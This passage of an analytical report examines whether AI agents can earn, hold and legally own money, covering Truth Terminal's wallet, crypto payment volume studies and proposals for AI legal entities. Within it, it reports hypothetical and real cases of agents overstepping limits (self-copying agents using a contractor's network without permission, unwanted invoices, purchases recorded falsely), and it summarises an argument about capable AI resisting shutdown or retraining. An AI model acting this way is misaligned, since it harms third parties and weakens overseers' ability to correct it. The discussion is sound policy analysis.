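Truth Terminal could not have sold the tokens anyway, because it could write posts but had no means of trading. Ayrey said in October 2024 that he managed its wallet. That month Truth Terminal posted on X that it had "no personal autonomy because I have no wallet". Armstrong asked whether its creator controlled its existing wallet, and offered to set up one that Truth Terminal could control. Truth Terminal replied by asking what species Russell was, possibly referring to Armstrong's dog, and the price of a token named Russell surged.

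Accounts agree that humans decided what happened to the money, but differ on how much control Ayrey had. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, apparently a repost of a December 2024 article, says withdrawals from the wallet that received Andreessen's gift needed approval from both Ayrey and a council. This safeguard may have been added later.

*Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that Ayrey found, after a review, that he was legally responsible for the wallet and for Truth Terminal's intellectual property. IQ.wiki adds that existing law treated the assets as his personal property. Neither account mentions a court ruling, so this was probably legal advice, but it matches what ordinary ownership rules would suggest. Owning the assets may also have exposed Ayrey to tax on tokens he could not easily sell.

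In early 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to hold the wallets and intellectual property. It can hire staff, make grants and buy chips to run AI models, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). That January, he and a finance committee accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the holding in Fartcoin, another joke token, on condition that the buyer not resell in a way that moved the market price.

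CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that Ayrey compared the structure to a guardianship or conservatorship and called it a short-term solution. According to Odaily (2025), he eventually aims to make Truth Terminal a sovereign entity. The comparison is loose, because a person under a guardian still owns her property and can have a court protect it, whereas Truth Terminal owns nothing and could not sue if the council wasted the money.

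Truth Terminal therefore moved from the first of the five arrangements, in which the operator owns everything, to something close to the second, in which humans control an organisation that owns the assets. Strangers could send a fortune to its wallets without anyone opening an account for it, but Ayrey needed a legal entity run by people to spend the money safely.

### Could an AI agent live entirely on crypto?

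Supporters of crypto can reply that Truth Terminal needed a foundation because its creator wanted to deal with the ordinary economy. An AI agent that both earns and spends crypto would not need an off-ramp. Xu describes a closed loop in which AI agents sell services and use the proceeds to rent computers and buy electricity, keeping themselves running without any human handling the money.

AI agents can already use crypto to buy some of what they need. Computing power is the most important purchase, because an agent that can't pay for it stops running. An agent could buy access to models from OpenRouter, or it could rent a machine on Akash Network, a marketplace that takes payment from a crypto wallet, and run a freely downloadable model on it. For smaller purchases, Base's *Pay for services with x402* explains that an agent with money in its wallet can use any x402 service without an account.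 The agent could probably have used crypto to pay nearly all of the $115 in costs on the checkout repair.

The largest suppliers are harder to do without. In May 2026 Amazon announced a payment feature, built with Coinbase and Stripe, for AI agents that run on its cloud service. AWS's *Agents that transact* lists web content, software tools and other AI agents among the things these agents can buy. The AI agent still runs inside a developer's Amazon account, so the developer gets the hosting bill and can close the account. Coinbase has a similar product that lets an AI agent pay x402 sellers from its operator's existing account. Both products are convenient for operators, but an AI agent that uses them still depends on its operator.

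An AI agent with only crypto would also struggle to advertise on Apple's or Meta's platforms, rent a shop or pay employees who expect dollars. A business that sells only software or data could manage without most of these. The agent could make a few more purchases with gift cards, which some websites sell for crypto.

Even when an AI agent pays in crypto, someone still has to convert it into ordinary money. The owner of a computer the agent rents pays for electricity and rent in ordinary money, so he will eventually sell the agent's tokens at an exchange that knows who he is. Agents also need money from outside. If they sold services only to one another, their payments for computing power would eventually use up their combined funds. To keep operating, they need people to keep buying crypto and spending it on what the agents produce.

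Earning is therefore the harder part. Most of the possible customers are other AI agents or people who already use crypto, and the shop owner with the broken checkout page is neither. Tenner's task market was open to AI agents but did not hold enough money to pay its advertised rewards.

An AI agent could earn without customers by trading. Gong expects decentralised finance, in which people lend and exchange crypto through smart contracts, to be the first real testing ground for transactions between AI agents, because software can already take part there without an account. An agent could borrow, lend or trade the same day it generated its key. It would need capital, though, and would compete with specialised trading programs that react in fractions of a second. Even a 10% profit on Tenner's $4.75 would be less than 50 cents, not enough to rent a server for long.

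## How much money do AI agents move through crypto payments?

x402 payments settle on public blockchains, so anyone can count them. The blockchain does not record whether the buyer was an AI agent or an ordinary script, or whether the same person controlled both buyer and seller. Estimates of what AI agents have moved through x402 since its launch in May 2025 range from about $150,000 to $73 million, and one count of x402 payments reaches $2.6 billion for a single month.

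The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, whose counts are among the most widely quoted, counted more than 100 million transactions on Base in one report, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The total had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*).

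Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, gives a total of $73 million across 176 million x402 payments, an average of about 41 cents each. Keyrock produced it with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which all have a commercial interest in AI agent payments. Even so, Harvey writes that the machine economy "just isn't doing commerce yet". Visa processes $14.5 trillion a year, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026), so it handles $73 million in less than three minutes.

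### How much of it looks like AI agents?

Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, tried to separate AI agents from other software for TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics company. The starting point was every payment since May 2025 that went through a known facilitator on Base, Solana or Polygon. That came to $52.7 million over 198.9 million settlements, an average of about 26 cents. Hodge then removed three kinds of payment that probably weren't real commerce:

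- payments from an address to itself
- bulk flows that came from only one or two payers
- payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers

This left $25.62 million, to which Hodge applied a permissive test and a strict one. Under the permissive test, a payer might be an AI agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, the payer also had to do this for months, and either appear in a public registry of AI agents or pay more than one seller.

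The share that appeared to come from AI agents was 0.6% (about $0.15 million) under the strict test and 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the permissive one. Hodge also reports that AI agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. That would be $60,000 to $132,000 a year, which is much closer to the strict estimate.

Hodge assumed that a true AI agent tries different services at different prices, while a script keeps paying the same price. Hodge acknowledges that this assumption may miss many AI agents that do one job and buy from one service. The ten-buyer rule could also remove a new seller with a few genuine customers. However, an ordinary script that buys at varying prices would pass the permissive test.

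Registration is also weak evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, the registry that the strict test uses, on three blockchains. Only 3% of registered AI agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file listing at least one service that others could contact.

### How much passes between independent parties?

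In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether x402 buyers and sellers were independent of each other. They examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, a total of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million.

The blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender of the transaction, so Ling and colleagues identified the payer from a record that the USDC program creates whenever someone uses a signed payment authorisation. This record names the wallet that signed, and they checked that the money had left the same wallet. Other services also use these authorisations, so the researchers kept only payments submitted by 30 known x402 facilitators.

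They then traced where the wallets' money had come from. They linked wallets that shared a funder if that funder dealt almost only with those wallets and one seller. They also linked wallets whose addresses shared an ending that was unlikely to occur by chance. They did not link wallets merely because the same exchange had funded them, since exchanges have many unrelated customers.

| Category | What happened | Share of settlements | Share of value | Value |
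|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Buyer and seller were in one linked group, though some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | No link between buyer and seller was found | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

The percentages that Ling and colleagues emphasise, 21.20% and 63.78%, are shares of the number of settlements. The shares by value are different because more than half the money was fictitious. Applying 63.78% to the $44.1 million would give $28 million of internal payments, almost four times the real figure.

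Ling and colleagues estimate the independent economy at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached sellers listed in Coinbase's Bazaar directory. The upper figure includes all internal and unattributed payments, because a linked group might be a wallet company paying for services on behalf of real customers.

Even the lower figure of $187,861 could be too high. Ling and colleagues note that finding no link between two wallets does not prove they are unrelated, so some of that money could come from sellers testing their own services. The figure could also be well below the true total, because the directory leaves out private services.

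Among wallets with at least 50 payments, those buying from advertised services paid in a strong daily rhythm, while those in linked groups paid at a nearly constant rate day and night. Much of the more plausible buying therefore seems to follow human hours, as we would expect if people set AI agents to work during the day.

### Why is the count cheap to inflate?

A facilitator usually pays the blockchain's transaction fee, so someone who controls both the buyer and the seller can send the same money between them repeatedly at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $355,583 in fees for all 136.7 million settlements, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

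In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in two weeks, then all stopped within the same two seconds. A larger group, linked to a payment service called lnpay, made 31.6 million payments. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets paid lnpay's receiving address. All but $6,917 of the $415,765 that arrived there, or 98%, went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues class these payments as internal rather than fictitious and make no claim about lnpay's intentions.

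Service operators and some crypto token promoters have reasons to inflate the number of payments. Public trackers rank services by how many payments they complete, and the promoters use high activity as a selling point.

The largest sustained fall in daily payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the dominant facilitator started charging a fee. At Coinbase's current price of $0.001 per transaction, lnpay's 31.6 million payments would cost more than $31,000. Some large groups also wound down within days of the fall, so the fee may not explain all of it.

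Adams (2026) reports in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* that x402 volume fell 93% during 2026. Chainalysis's total could still grow because it is cumulative. Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million settlements in November 2025, but an average of about 145,500 a day in the first half of 2026, or about 4.4 million a month.

### Why do other totals run into billions?

*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, counted 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026. The count included every payment that used a signed USDC authorisation. x402 relies on these authorisations, but so do shop checkouts, trading venues and bridges, which move tokens from one blockchain to another. A single bridge on Arbitrum accounted for 88% of the money, and the total without it was $317 million.

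Bitquery attributes about 71% of the payments to AI agents, mainly because they were so small, and values them at about $57,000 in total. That seems too low, because 5.7 million one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to $57,000. On Base, one wallet sent another 13.2 million payments over 52 days, averaging about 0.7 cents each, or roughly $55,000 a month. A total nearer $100,000 would fit Bitquery's own data better, and most of it would come from these two repetitive flows. Bitquery puts the remaining activity at about 2.2 million payments a month among thousands of buyers and sellers.

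Different definitions can lead to opposite findings. Bitquery describes Solana as the one blockchain where these payments resemble a real market, because no seller received more than 5.4% of them on the August day it sampled. But Ling and colleagues found that a single recipient took 64.5% of x402 settlements on Solana. Bitquery counted any payment of up to a cent, including spam, if someone other than the sender paid the network fee. Ling and colleagues counted payments through known x402 facilitators over nine months.

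Published totals can differ widely for the same period. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for one 30-day window, which ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. The data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchains. An analyst at Artemis, another data company, then removed wallets that paid themselves or moved money in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a venture firm that invests in crypto, so he had little reason to prefer the smallest number.

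Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research with Artemis, reports 109.6 million x402 transactions totaling $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, excluding wash trades and tests. Visa says the average payment was a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. Visa may have meant the median, since a few large payments can greatly raise the average.

The best figure to use depends on the question.

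| Question | Most suitable figure |
|---|---|
| How much money has passed through x402? | $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025 (Hodge) |
| How much remains without obvious wash trades and tests? | $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026 (Visa) |
| How much passed between independent parties? | $187,861 to $20.3 million on Base over 280 days (Ling and colleagues) |
| How much came from AI agents? | About $0.15 million to $1.9 million since May 2025 (Hodge) |
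| How much USDC moves by signed authorisation, for any purpose? | $2.59 billion in August 2026 (Bitquery) |

None of these figures covers everything AI agents spend, because they all leave out card payments, such as the one Saul tried to make to TestFi, and most leave out other protocols. Visa reports that the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402 from Stripe and Tempo, settled about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks. *Agentic Payments*, a dataset from the data company Dune, includes that protocol's payments only if they settle on Tempo's blockchain.

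### Do any of them earn and keep money?

Most of these figures measure spending, and the money usually comes from people. Grigera Naón describes developers who put an allowance in an AI agent's wallet and let it buy data, computing power or code checks without asking. Around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work. The repeat deposits also suggest that the wallets depend on their operators for money, as in the first of the five arrangements.

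The same data give some idea of what sellers earn. Bitquery found that 54,383 addresses on Base received at least one payment in August 2026, and the median seller received $2.50 that month. That is not enough to rent most servers, let alone run a model on one. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August, although 97% of those with at least 1,000 payments in July were still selling.

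Ling and colleagues found similarly low earnings among sellers in Coinbase's directory. Of the 624 receiving addresses that had taken a payment on Base, the median address had earned $3.96 in total, and only 97 had earned $100 or more.

Few of the better-known sellers are independent AI agents. Levine's examples include Firecrawl, which charges a cent to collect data from a web page, and Freepik, which sells generated images. These are ordinary companies whose customers are software, and they also accept cards. A company's receiving address looks the same as an AI agent's on a blockchain.

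Xiong and colleagues came closer to measuring what individual AI agents receive. They credited a payment to a registered AI agent only if no other agent listed the same wallet at the time. They also could not count payments through escrow, so their method gives a lower bound on each agent's income. But the registry initially sets an AI agent's payment wallet to its owner's address, so the money may go straight to a person. The method also does not subtract costs, so it cannot show whether an agent made a profit.

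The profits from AI Village's merchandise stores are better evidence of earnings, but they came from ordinary retail sales in which people handled the verification. None of the x402 studies identifies an AI agent that paid its own costs from customers' money and kept the rest. Blockchain records could show the income and some of the costs, but not whether the AI agent alone controlled what was left.

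## What legal status has been proposed for AI agents?

If AI agents start to earn and keep money, lawmakers will have to decide who is legally responsible for them. Most proposals would keep a named person or company responsible for each agent, and only a few would let an agent own anything itself.

### Registering AI agents

Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, proposes that AI agents that trade online by themselves should have to be registered, and that anyone dealing with one should have to check its registration. A named person or company would accept legal responsibility for the agent, and every customer would learn who that was. These rules would be similar to existing ones for workers, who have to show identity documents to get a job, and for businesses, which have to register a name, an address and someone whom others can sue.

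Hadfield thinks the law may eventually need to go further and let people sue the AI agent itself, which would then need its own assets. She reasons that courts rarely hold people responsible for events they could not have foreseen. This argument is stronger for accidents and fraud than for contracts, because an operator is generally bound by the deals its agent makes, even ones the operator did not foresee.

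In a related proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, its own identifier. Someone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up its safety certificates, its past incidents and whom to contact to shut it down.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators. An operator would register an AI agent with an independent registry and receive an identifier that works like a car's number plate. The owner of the shop with the broken checkout page would see the identifier but not the operator's name. If the repair went wrong, she could ask the registry to trace the operator. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing its model, its test results and what the operator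 had authorised it to do. It would have to track agents that split, merge or copy themselves, with lifespans from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

This scheme needs no new law because companies could adopt it voluntarily, but dishonest operators could stay out. It would work much better if banks, marketplaces and hosting companies refused unregistered AI agents. Part of the burden would fall on ordinary people, who might then have to prove that they were not software.

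An AI agent with no operator could not register, because its identifier has to be traceable to a legal person. Hadfield and colleagues would probably see that as an advantage. They worry about rogue AI agents building up wealth, and suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it.

### The A-corp

Registration depends on being able to tell which AI agent did what. Arbel and colleagues show why this is difficult with a hypothetical example set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up her home internet. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out temporary AI agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The temporary agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whether Claude and its copies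 were one AI agent or 18.

There is no obvious way to count AI agents, because copies of one model may have different memories and tasks, while agents built on different models may pursue the same goal. The law needs to connect each action to a human who is accountable for it, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They think it must also identify the AI agent itself ("thick" identity), so that a penalty affects the software that caused the harm.

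Their A-corp avoids the counting problem. Anything done with an A-corp's digital credentials is legally the act of that A-corp, however many copies are inside it. Suppose a woman registers an A-corp, puts $500 into it and gives its master key to an AI manager. The checkout repair would then go like this:

1. **Delegation.** The manager starts two copies of itself and gives each a token, a digital permission with limits. One copy may agree to jobs worth up to $200. The other may edit the customer's website but may not spend money.
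2. **Contract.** The first copy offers to do the repair for $200. The shop owner's software checks that the token is genuine and covers a contract of that size. Her contract is with the A-corp.
3. **Payment.** The second copy fixes the page, and the shop owner pays the A-corp. After $115 in costs, the A-corp has $585. The manager shuts both copies down.
4. **Dispute.** The page fails again and the shop loses $3,000 in sales. The shop owner sues the A-corp, and the signed records show which token authorised the work, so she doesn't need to find the copies. If she wins, she can collect $585.

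The A-corp's owner would normally lose only what she had put in. A court could make her pay more if, for example, she had given the A-corp too little capital or used it for fraud.

The scheme depends on banks, email providers and customers checking the tokens. An action without a valid certificate does not legally count as the A-corp's. A shop owner who didn't check might therefore have no contract with anyone, whereas today's rules would bind the operator. Large companies could build the checks into their software, but a small shop would need its marketplace to run them.

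Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to obey the law because an AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. An A-corp's AI managers would therefore avoid fines, and would share the keys only with AI agents that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt.

The judgment-proof problem is a serious objection, because an A-corp with $585 has little to lose. It is also unclear whether current AI agents protect their businesses this carefully. The Qwen agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial sent $12,350 in unwanted invoices. Its operator shut it down, though nobody had told the agent that this would be the penalty.

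An A-corp might still have trouble opening a bank account. Its public ownership record would help, but the bank has to identify a human in control of the company, and an owner who left everything to the AI manager might not qualify.

### Delaware's AI company

Delaware has drafted a law to create a new kind of legal entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. An AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of the company Norm Ai described the proposal in July 2026 in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that a ban would fail and that AI businesses would move offshore or onto anonymous networks, where no court could reach them.

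The rules are in a draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). They include several safeguards:

- Each AIC has exactly one member, its owner, and dissolves if it has none. This rules out Bayern's company without members.
- During a trial period of 30 months, the member must itself be a Delaware company or similar body, with a named human as its contact.
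- The AI manager must record every action it takes.
- The AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash, set by the Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount.

The draft also presumes that an AIC knows any fact its AI agent has or can work out. If the AI agent noticed that the shop owner had typed $2,000 instead of $200, the AIC could not claim ignorance.

The rules on liability are less clear. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, says one purpose is to protect owners from automatic liability for the company's debts (Spotlight Delaware (2026)). Suppose the minimum capital is $25,000, and an AIC with $30,000 orders the wrong jars and owes its client $200,000. One section protects the member if the AIC had enough capital at the time of the mistake. But another requires the member to keep adding capital and lets creditors enforce that duty. After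 the judgment, the AIC would need more than $225,000 in assets, so the member might have to supply about $195,000. The two sections could lead to opposite results, and legislators would have to choose between them.

An AIC cannot operate as a bank, but the draft assumes it will have a deposit account. Opening one should be easier for an AIC than for an A-corp with a passive owner, because the bank could identify a member who has the power to alter the AI agent or dissolve the company at any time.

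The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the plan's two public advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of a firm building it. Delaware also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware, and the Secretary of State has welcomed the prospect of more. These interests are a good reason for someone independent to set the minimum capital, though they don't show that the safeguards are bad. The legislature is unlikely to consider the bill until 2027.

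### Argentina's automated company

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" promoted by President Javier Milei. The bill proposes less than that name suggests. Article 14 of the May draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an "automated company" as one that does its ordinary business through AI agents or other autonomous software, with no human workers. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its own assets for harm its software causes.

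Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that such a company could have no shareholders. That doesn't fit Article 1, which requires "one or more persons" to form any company, though those persons could be other companies. The bill also creates a legal form for blockchain organisations. Stanciuc notes that a human must represent the organisation, and that a human promoter has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

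Experts told the news agency EFE that the bill would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). The criticism has some force, because an automated company may have few assets and the draft generally limits how much its members can lose. At a Senate hearing in June, critics also raised concerns about money laundering and jobs (Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The government then decided to rewrite the part on automated companies (El Día's *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). The bill had not become law by late September.

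### Rights to contract and own property

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the A-corp's three inventors, had earlier gone further, arguing in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage in their own right. They wanted to protect people, not to benefit the AI systems.

One proposal is to give economic rights to future AI systems that are highly capable and have goals people don't share. People would want to shut such a system down or retrain it, and it would want to stop them. The two sides would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. A right not to be harmed, like the protection some animals have, would change little. Economic rights would let the two sides make many small, profitable deals, so that each would lose future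 income by attacking.

A simplified calculation shows when this works. Suppose trade is worth $v$ a year to the AI system, an attack would bring a single gain of $A$, and each year's income counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the previous year's. Trading is better if

$$\frac{v}{1-\delta} > A$$

If trade brings $10 million a year and $\delta$ is 0.9, trading is worth $100 million in total. The AI system would keep the peace if it could gain $60 million by attacking, but not if it could gain $300 million.

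The main reply is that $A$ may grow as AI systems become more powerful, while $v$ may shrink because people have less to offer them. Rights might then keep the peace only while people and AI systems were fairly evenly matched. Owning property could also speed up this change, since an AI system could spend its savings on more computing power and political influence.

Another difficulty is that the AI system has to trust people to keep respecting its property, even though a legislature could repeal the law and a developer could retrain the model. The A-corp is weaker in this respect because a human owns it. If the owner can withdraw the profits or replace the manager, the AI agent has less to lose by misbehaving.

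The argument also depends on AI systems having consistent preferences. Evidence on current models is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models behaved as if maximising a stable set of preferences, but also a study that challenged whether their preferences are stable.

### Electronic personality

In February 2017, long before AI agents could do paid work, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to explore making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. This was one of several long-term options, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

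More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personality fitted. Treating a robot like a human would imply that it had human rights. Treating it like a company would not work either, because companies have humans who represent and direct them. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

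The objection about companies applies only partly to an A-corp or an AIC. Both have owners, but no human directs their daily business.

Supporters of personhood now mostly give practical reasons. If an AI agent were a legal person, a customer could sue it directly and the tax authority could tax it. Hadfield and colleagues add that customers may be reluctant to deal with an AI agent they can't sue. They also mention a moral reason, that AI agents might have wellbeing of their own to protect.

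Hadfield and colleagues are not convinced that personhood is needed, because courts can already hold someone accountable under company law and the law on accidents. They warn that people could escape liability by shifting it to an AI agent. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a similar case in 2017, arguing that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighed any moral interests the status might protect. Copying adds to this difficulty, because if every copy were a person, an operator could create a thousand new defendants in a minute, with no money to pay damages.

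The practical reasons for legal personhood support an AI-run company with a known owner and enough capital at least as well. The case for making the AI agent itself a legal person therefore depends mainly on whether it has interests of its own, or on Salib and Goldstein's argument about peace.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Who stands behind the AI agent | Arrangement it would open |
|---|---|---|---|
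| Registration and IDs | Designs that companies could adopt voluntarily | The registered operator | None, but it would make 1 and 2 easier |
| A-corp | Academic proposal | A human owner | 3 |
| Delaware's AIC | Draft bill | One member | 3, though the member can end it |
| Argentina's automated company | Bill before the Senate, under revision | One or more members | 2, or 3 if the members are passive |
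| Contract and property rights | Academic proposal | Nobody, necessarily | 5 |
| Electronic personality | Parliamentary request in 2017, since abandoned | Left open | 5 |

### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are the three US states that have enacted bars on AI personhood. Under Idaho's 2022 law, artificial intelligence, animals, objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota changed its general definition of a "person" in 2023 to exclude AI. Utah's 2024 law prohibits government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI and in a list of other things that includes plants and weather.

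All three block the fifth arrangement, in which the AI agent is the legal owner. None of them covers who may manage a company, so they don't prevent an AI agent from running one. Other rules, such as those on company directors, may still require a human.

These laws could cause trouble for a Delaware AIC that did business in Idaho or Utah. The AIC's lawyers would argue that the company, not the AI agent, is the person. But an opponent could quote Delaware's draft, which defines "person" to include an AI agent when it refers to the manager. A court would probably still accept the AIC as a company, since that definition only lets the manager do its job.

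Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes much further. It would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts. If it passed, Manfred could not be the official manager of Aineko LLC, the company that ClawBank registered in Ohio. But a human manager who approved whatever Manfred suggested would apparently comply, because the ban concerns formal positions.

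The Ohio bill would also assign an AI system's assets to the people or organisations responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. That would help settle who owns the money in a wallet whose operator has disappeared. But the money could, oddly, go to the company that trained the model if no other responsible party remained.

Some new laws restrict particular jobs instead. Delaware has barred AI agents from holding licences as nurses, physicians or physician assistants since 23 April 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The nursing provisions, in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code*, apply to any "nonhuman entity". An AIC could presumably still own a clinic's computers or handle its bookings, but licensed humans would have to treat the patients.

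## Do these barriers or model skill set the date?

Forecasts of when AI agents will support themselves often disagree because the forecasters have different arrangements in mind. An AI agent that uses its operator's accounts needs no change in the law, but one that legally owns its money cannot exist until a legislature acts. The forecasts also need a common milestone, and a reasonable one is the first year in which an AI agent could cover its running costs for twelve months with money from unrelated customers.

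### Finding the last condition

An AI agent has to do work that somebody will pay for, find that customer, receive the money and keep it somewhere. It can't support itself until it can do all of these, so the date depends on whichever condition comes last. There may be several routes, such as a company with a bank account or a company that holds crypto, and the agent needs only one of them. For each route we take the latest date among its conditions, and then we pick the route with the earliest result:

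$$T_a = \min_{r \in R_a}\ \max_{c \in C_r}\ t_{r,c}$$

where $T_a$ is the date for arrangement $a$, $R_a$ is the set of routes to it, $C_r$ is the set of conditions on route $r$, and $t_{r,c}$ is the date when condition $c$ is met on that route.

Suppose an AI agent repairs checkout pages through a company in which no person makes decisions (the third of the five arrangements). The dates below illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

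| Condition | Ordinary LLC with a bank account | New type of AI company with a bank account | Ordinary LLC paid in stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent makes a steady profit from repairs | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| The law allows the company | 2026 | 2029 | 2026 |
| The company has somewhere to keep its money | 2031 | 2030 | 2026 |
| Enough customers pay that way | 2026 | 2026 | 2033 |
| Route opens | 2031 | 2030 | 2033 |

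The answer is 2030. Taking the earliest date in each row and then the latest of those would wrongly give 2028, because it combines a crypto wallet available in 2026 with customers who pay in dollars, and the company would have nowhere to put the dollars.

In this example, the date depends on when the new company can get a bank account. If banks were ready in 2027, the date would be only one year earlier, because the new type of company would not exist until 2029. A model that could make a profit in 2027 instead of 2028 would not change the date. But if models could not make steady profits until 2032, skill would set the date, and no reform of banking or company law would make it earlier.

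### The answer differs across the five arrangements

When an AI agent uses accounts belonging to its operator or to a company that people control, somebody has already met the legal conditions. The remaining obstacles are finding customers, making a profit, and getting permission from the websites and banks involved. Some operator may already have an agent that pays for itself without the public knowing, since operators don't have to publish their finances.

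A company where no person makes decisions depends more on banks, because a bank must name a human who controls the company. If banks accept a passive owner in that role, such companies could appear without any announcement.

An AI agent with the only key to a crypto wallet can already hold money, so skill and demand come last.

A model's skill has almost no effect on when an AI agent could legally own its income. That depends on legislatures, and three US states would first have to repeal their bans on AI personhood.

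### Which obstacles in the trials were about skill?

The field trials allow a rough check. For each obstacle, we can ask whether a more skilled AI agent with the same papers (documents, accounts and permissions) would have got past it honestly, and whether the same agent would have done so with all the papers that a human running the same business would have.

| Obstacle | More skilled, same papers | Same skill, full papers | Likely cause |
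|---|---|---|---|
| Saul's browser used up the computer's memory | Yes | No | Skill |
| Vendo recorded purchases it had never made | Yes | No | Skill |
| Saul could not pay the app-testing service | Probably | Yes | Either change would have helped |
| Tenner's email bounced for lack of a reverse DNS record | No | Yes | Papers |
| Payment platforms took two days and Tenner had one | No | No | Time |
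| Bot filters blocked posts on forums | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Rules against software |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven AI agents found no paying customer | Possibly | No | Ambiguous |
| The AI agent with $7 received nothing for its bounties | Unclear | Unclear | Ambiguous |

Bot filters are hard to classify. As with CAPTCHAs, a more skilled AI agent might get through one but still break the site's rules. Ordinary papers don't help much either, since Saul didn't get past the filter even with the forum owner's permission. A signature that the website recognised would have helped, so the classification depends on whether such a signature counts as one of the papers.

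The seven AI agents' lack of customers is ambiguous for a different reason. More legal documents would have made little difference, but even a better salesperson might have sold nothing in three days. The bounties may have gone unpaid because of identity checks, slow reviewers or bad code.

Two "no" answers can also mean that the AI agent needed both improvements at once. An agent that writes faulty code and has no payout account will not get paid if it gets only better coding skill or only an account. The trials did not vary skill or papers in a controlled way, so they can't show whether this happened.

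AI Village comes closest to a test of skill alone. Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that its AI agents raised about $2,000 for charity in one year and $510 the next, even though the later models were much more capable. Most of the earlier donations came from people following the campaign, and fewer people followed the second one. The organisers had also closed the agents' chat to humans, who had previously offered help and suggestions.

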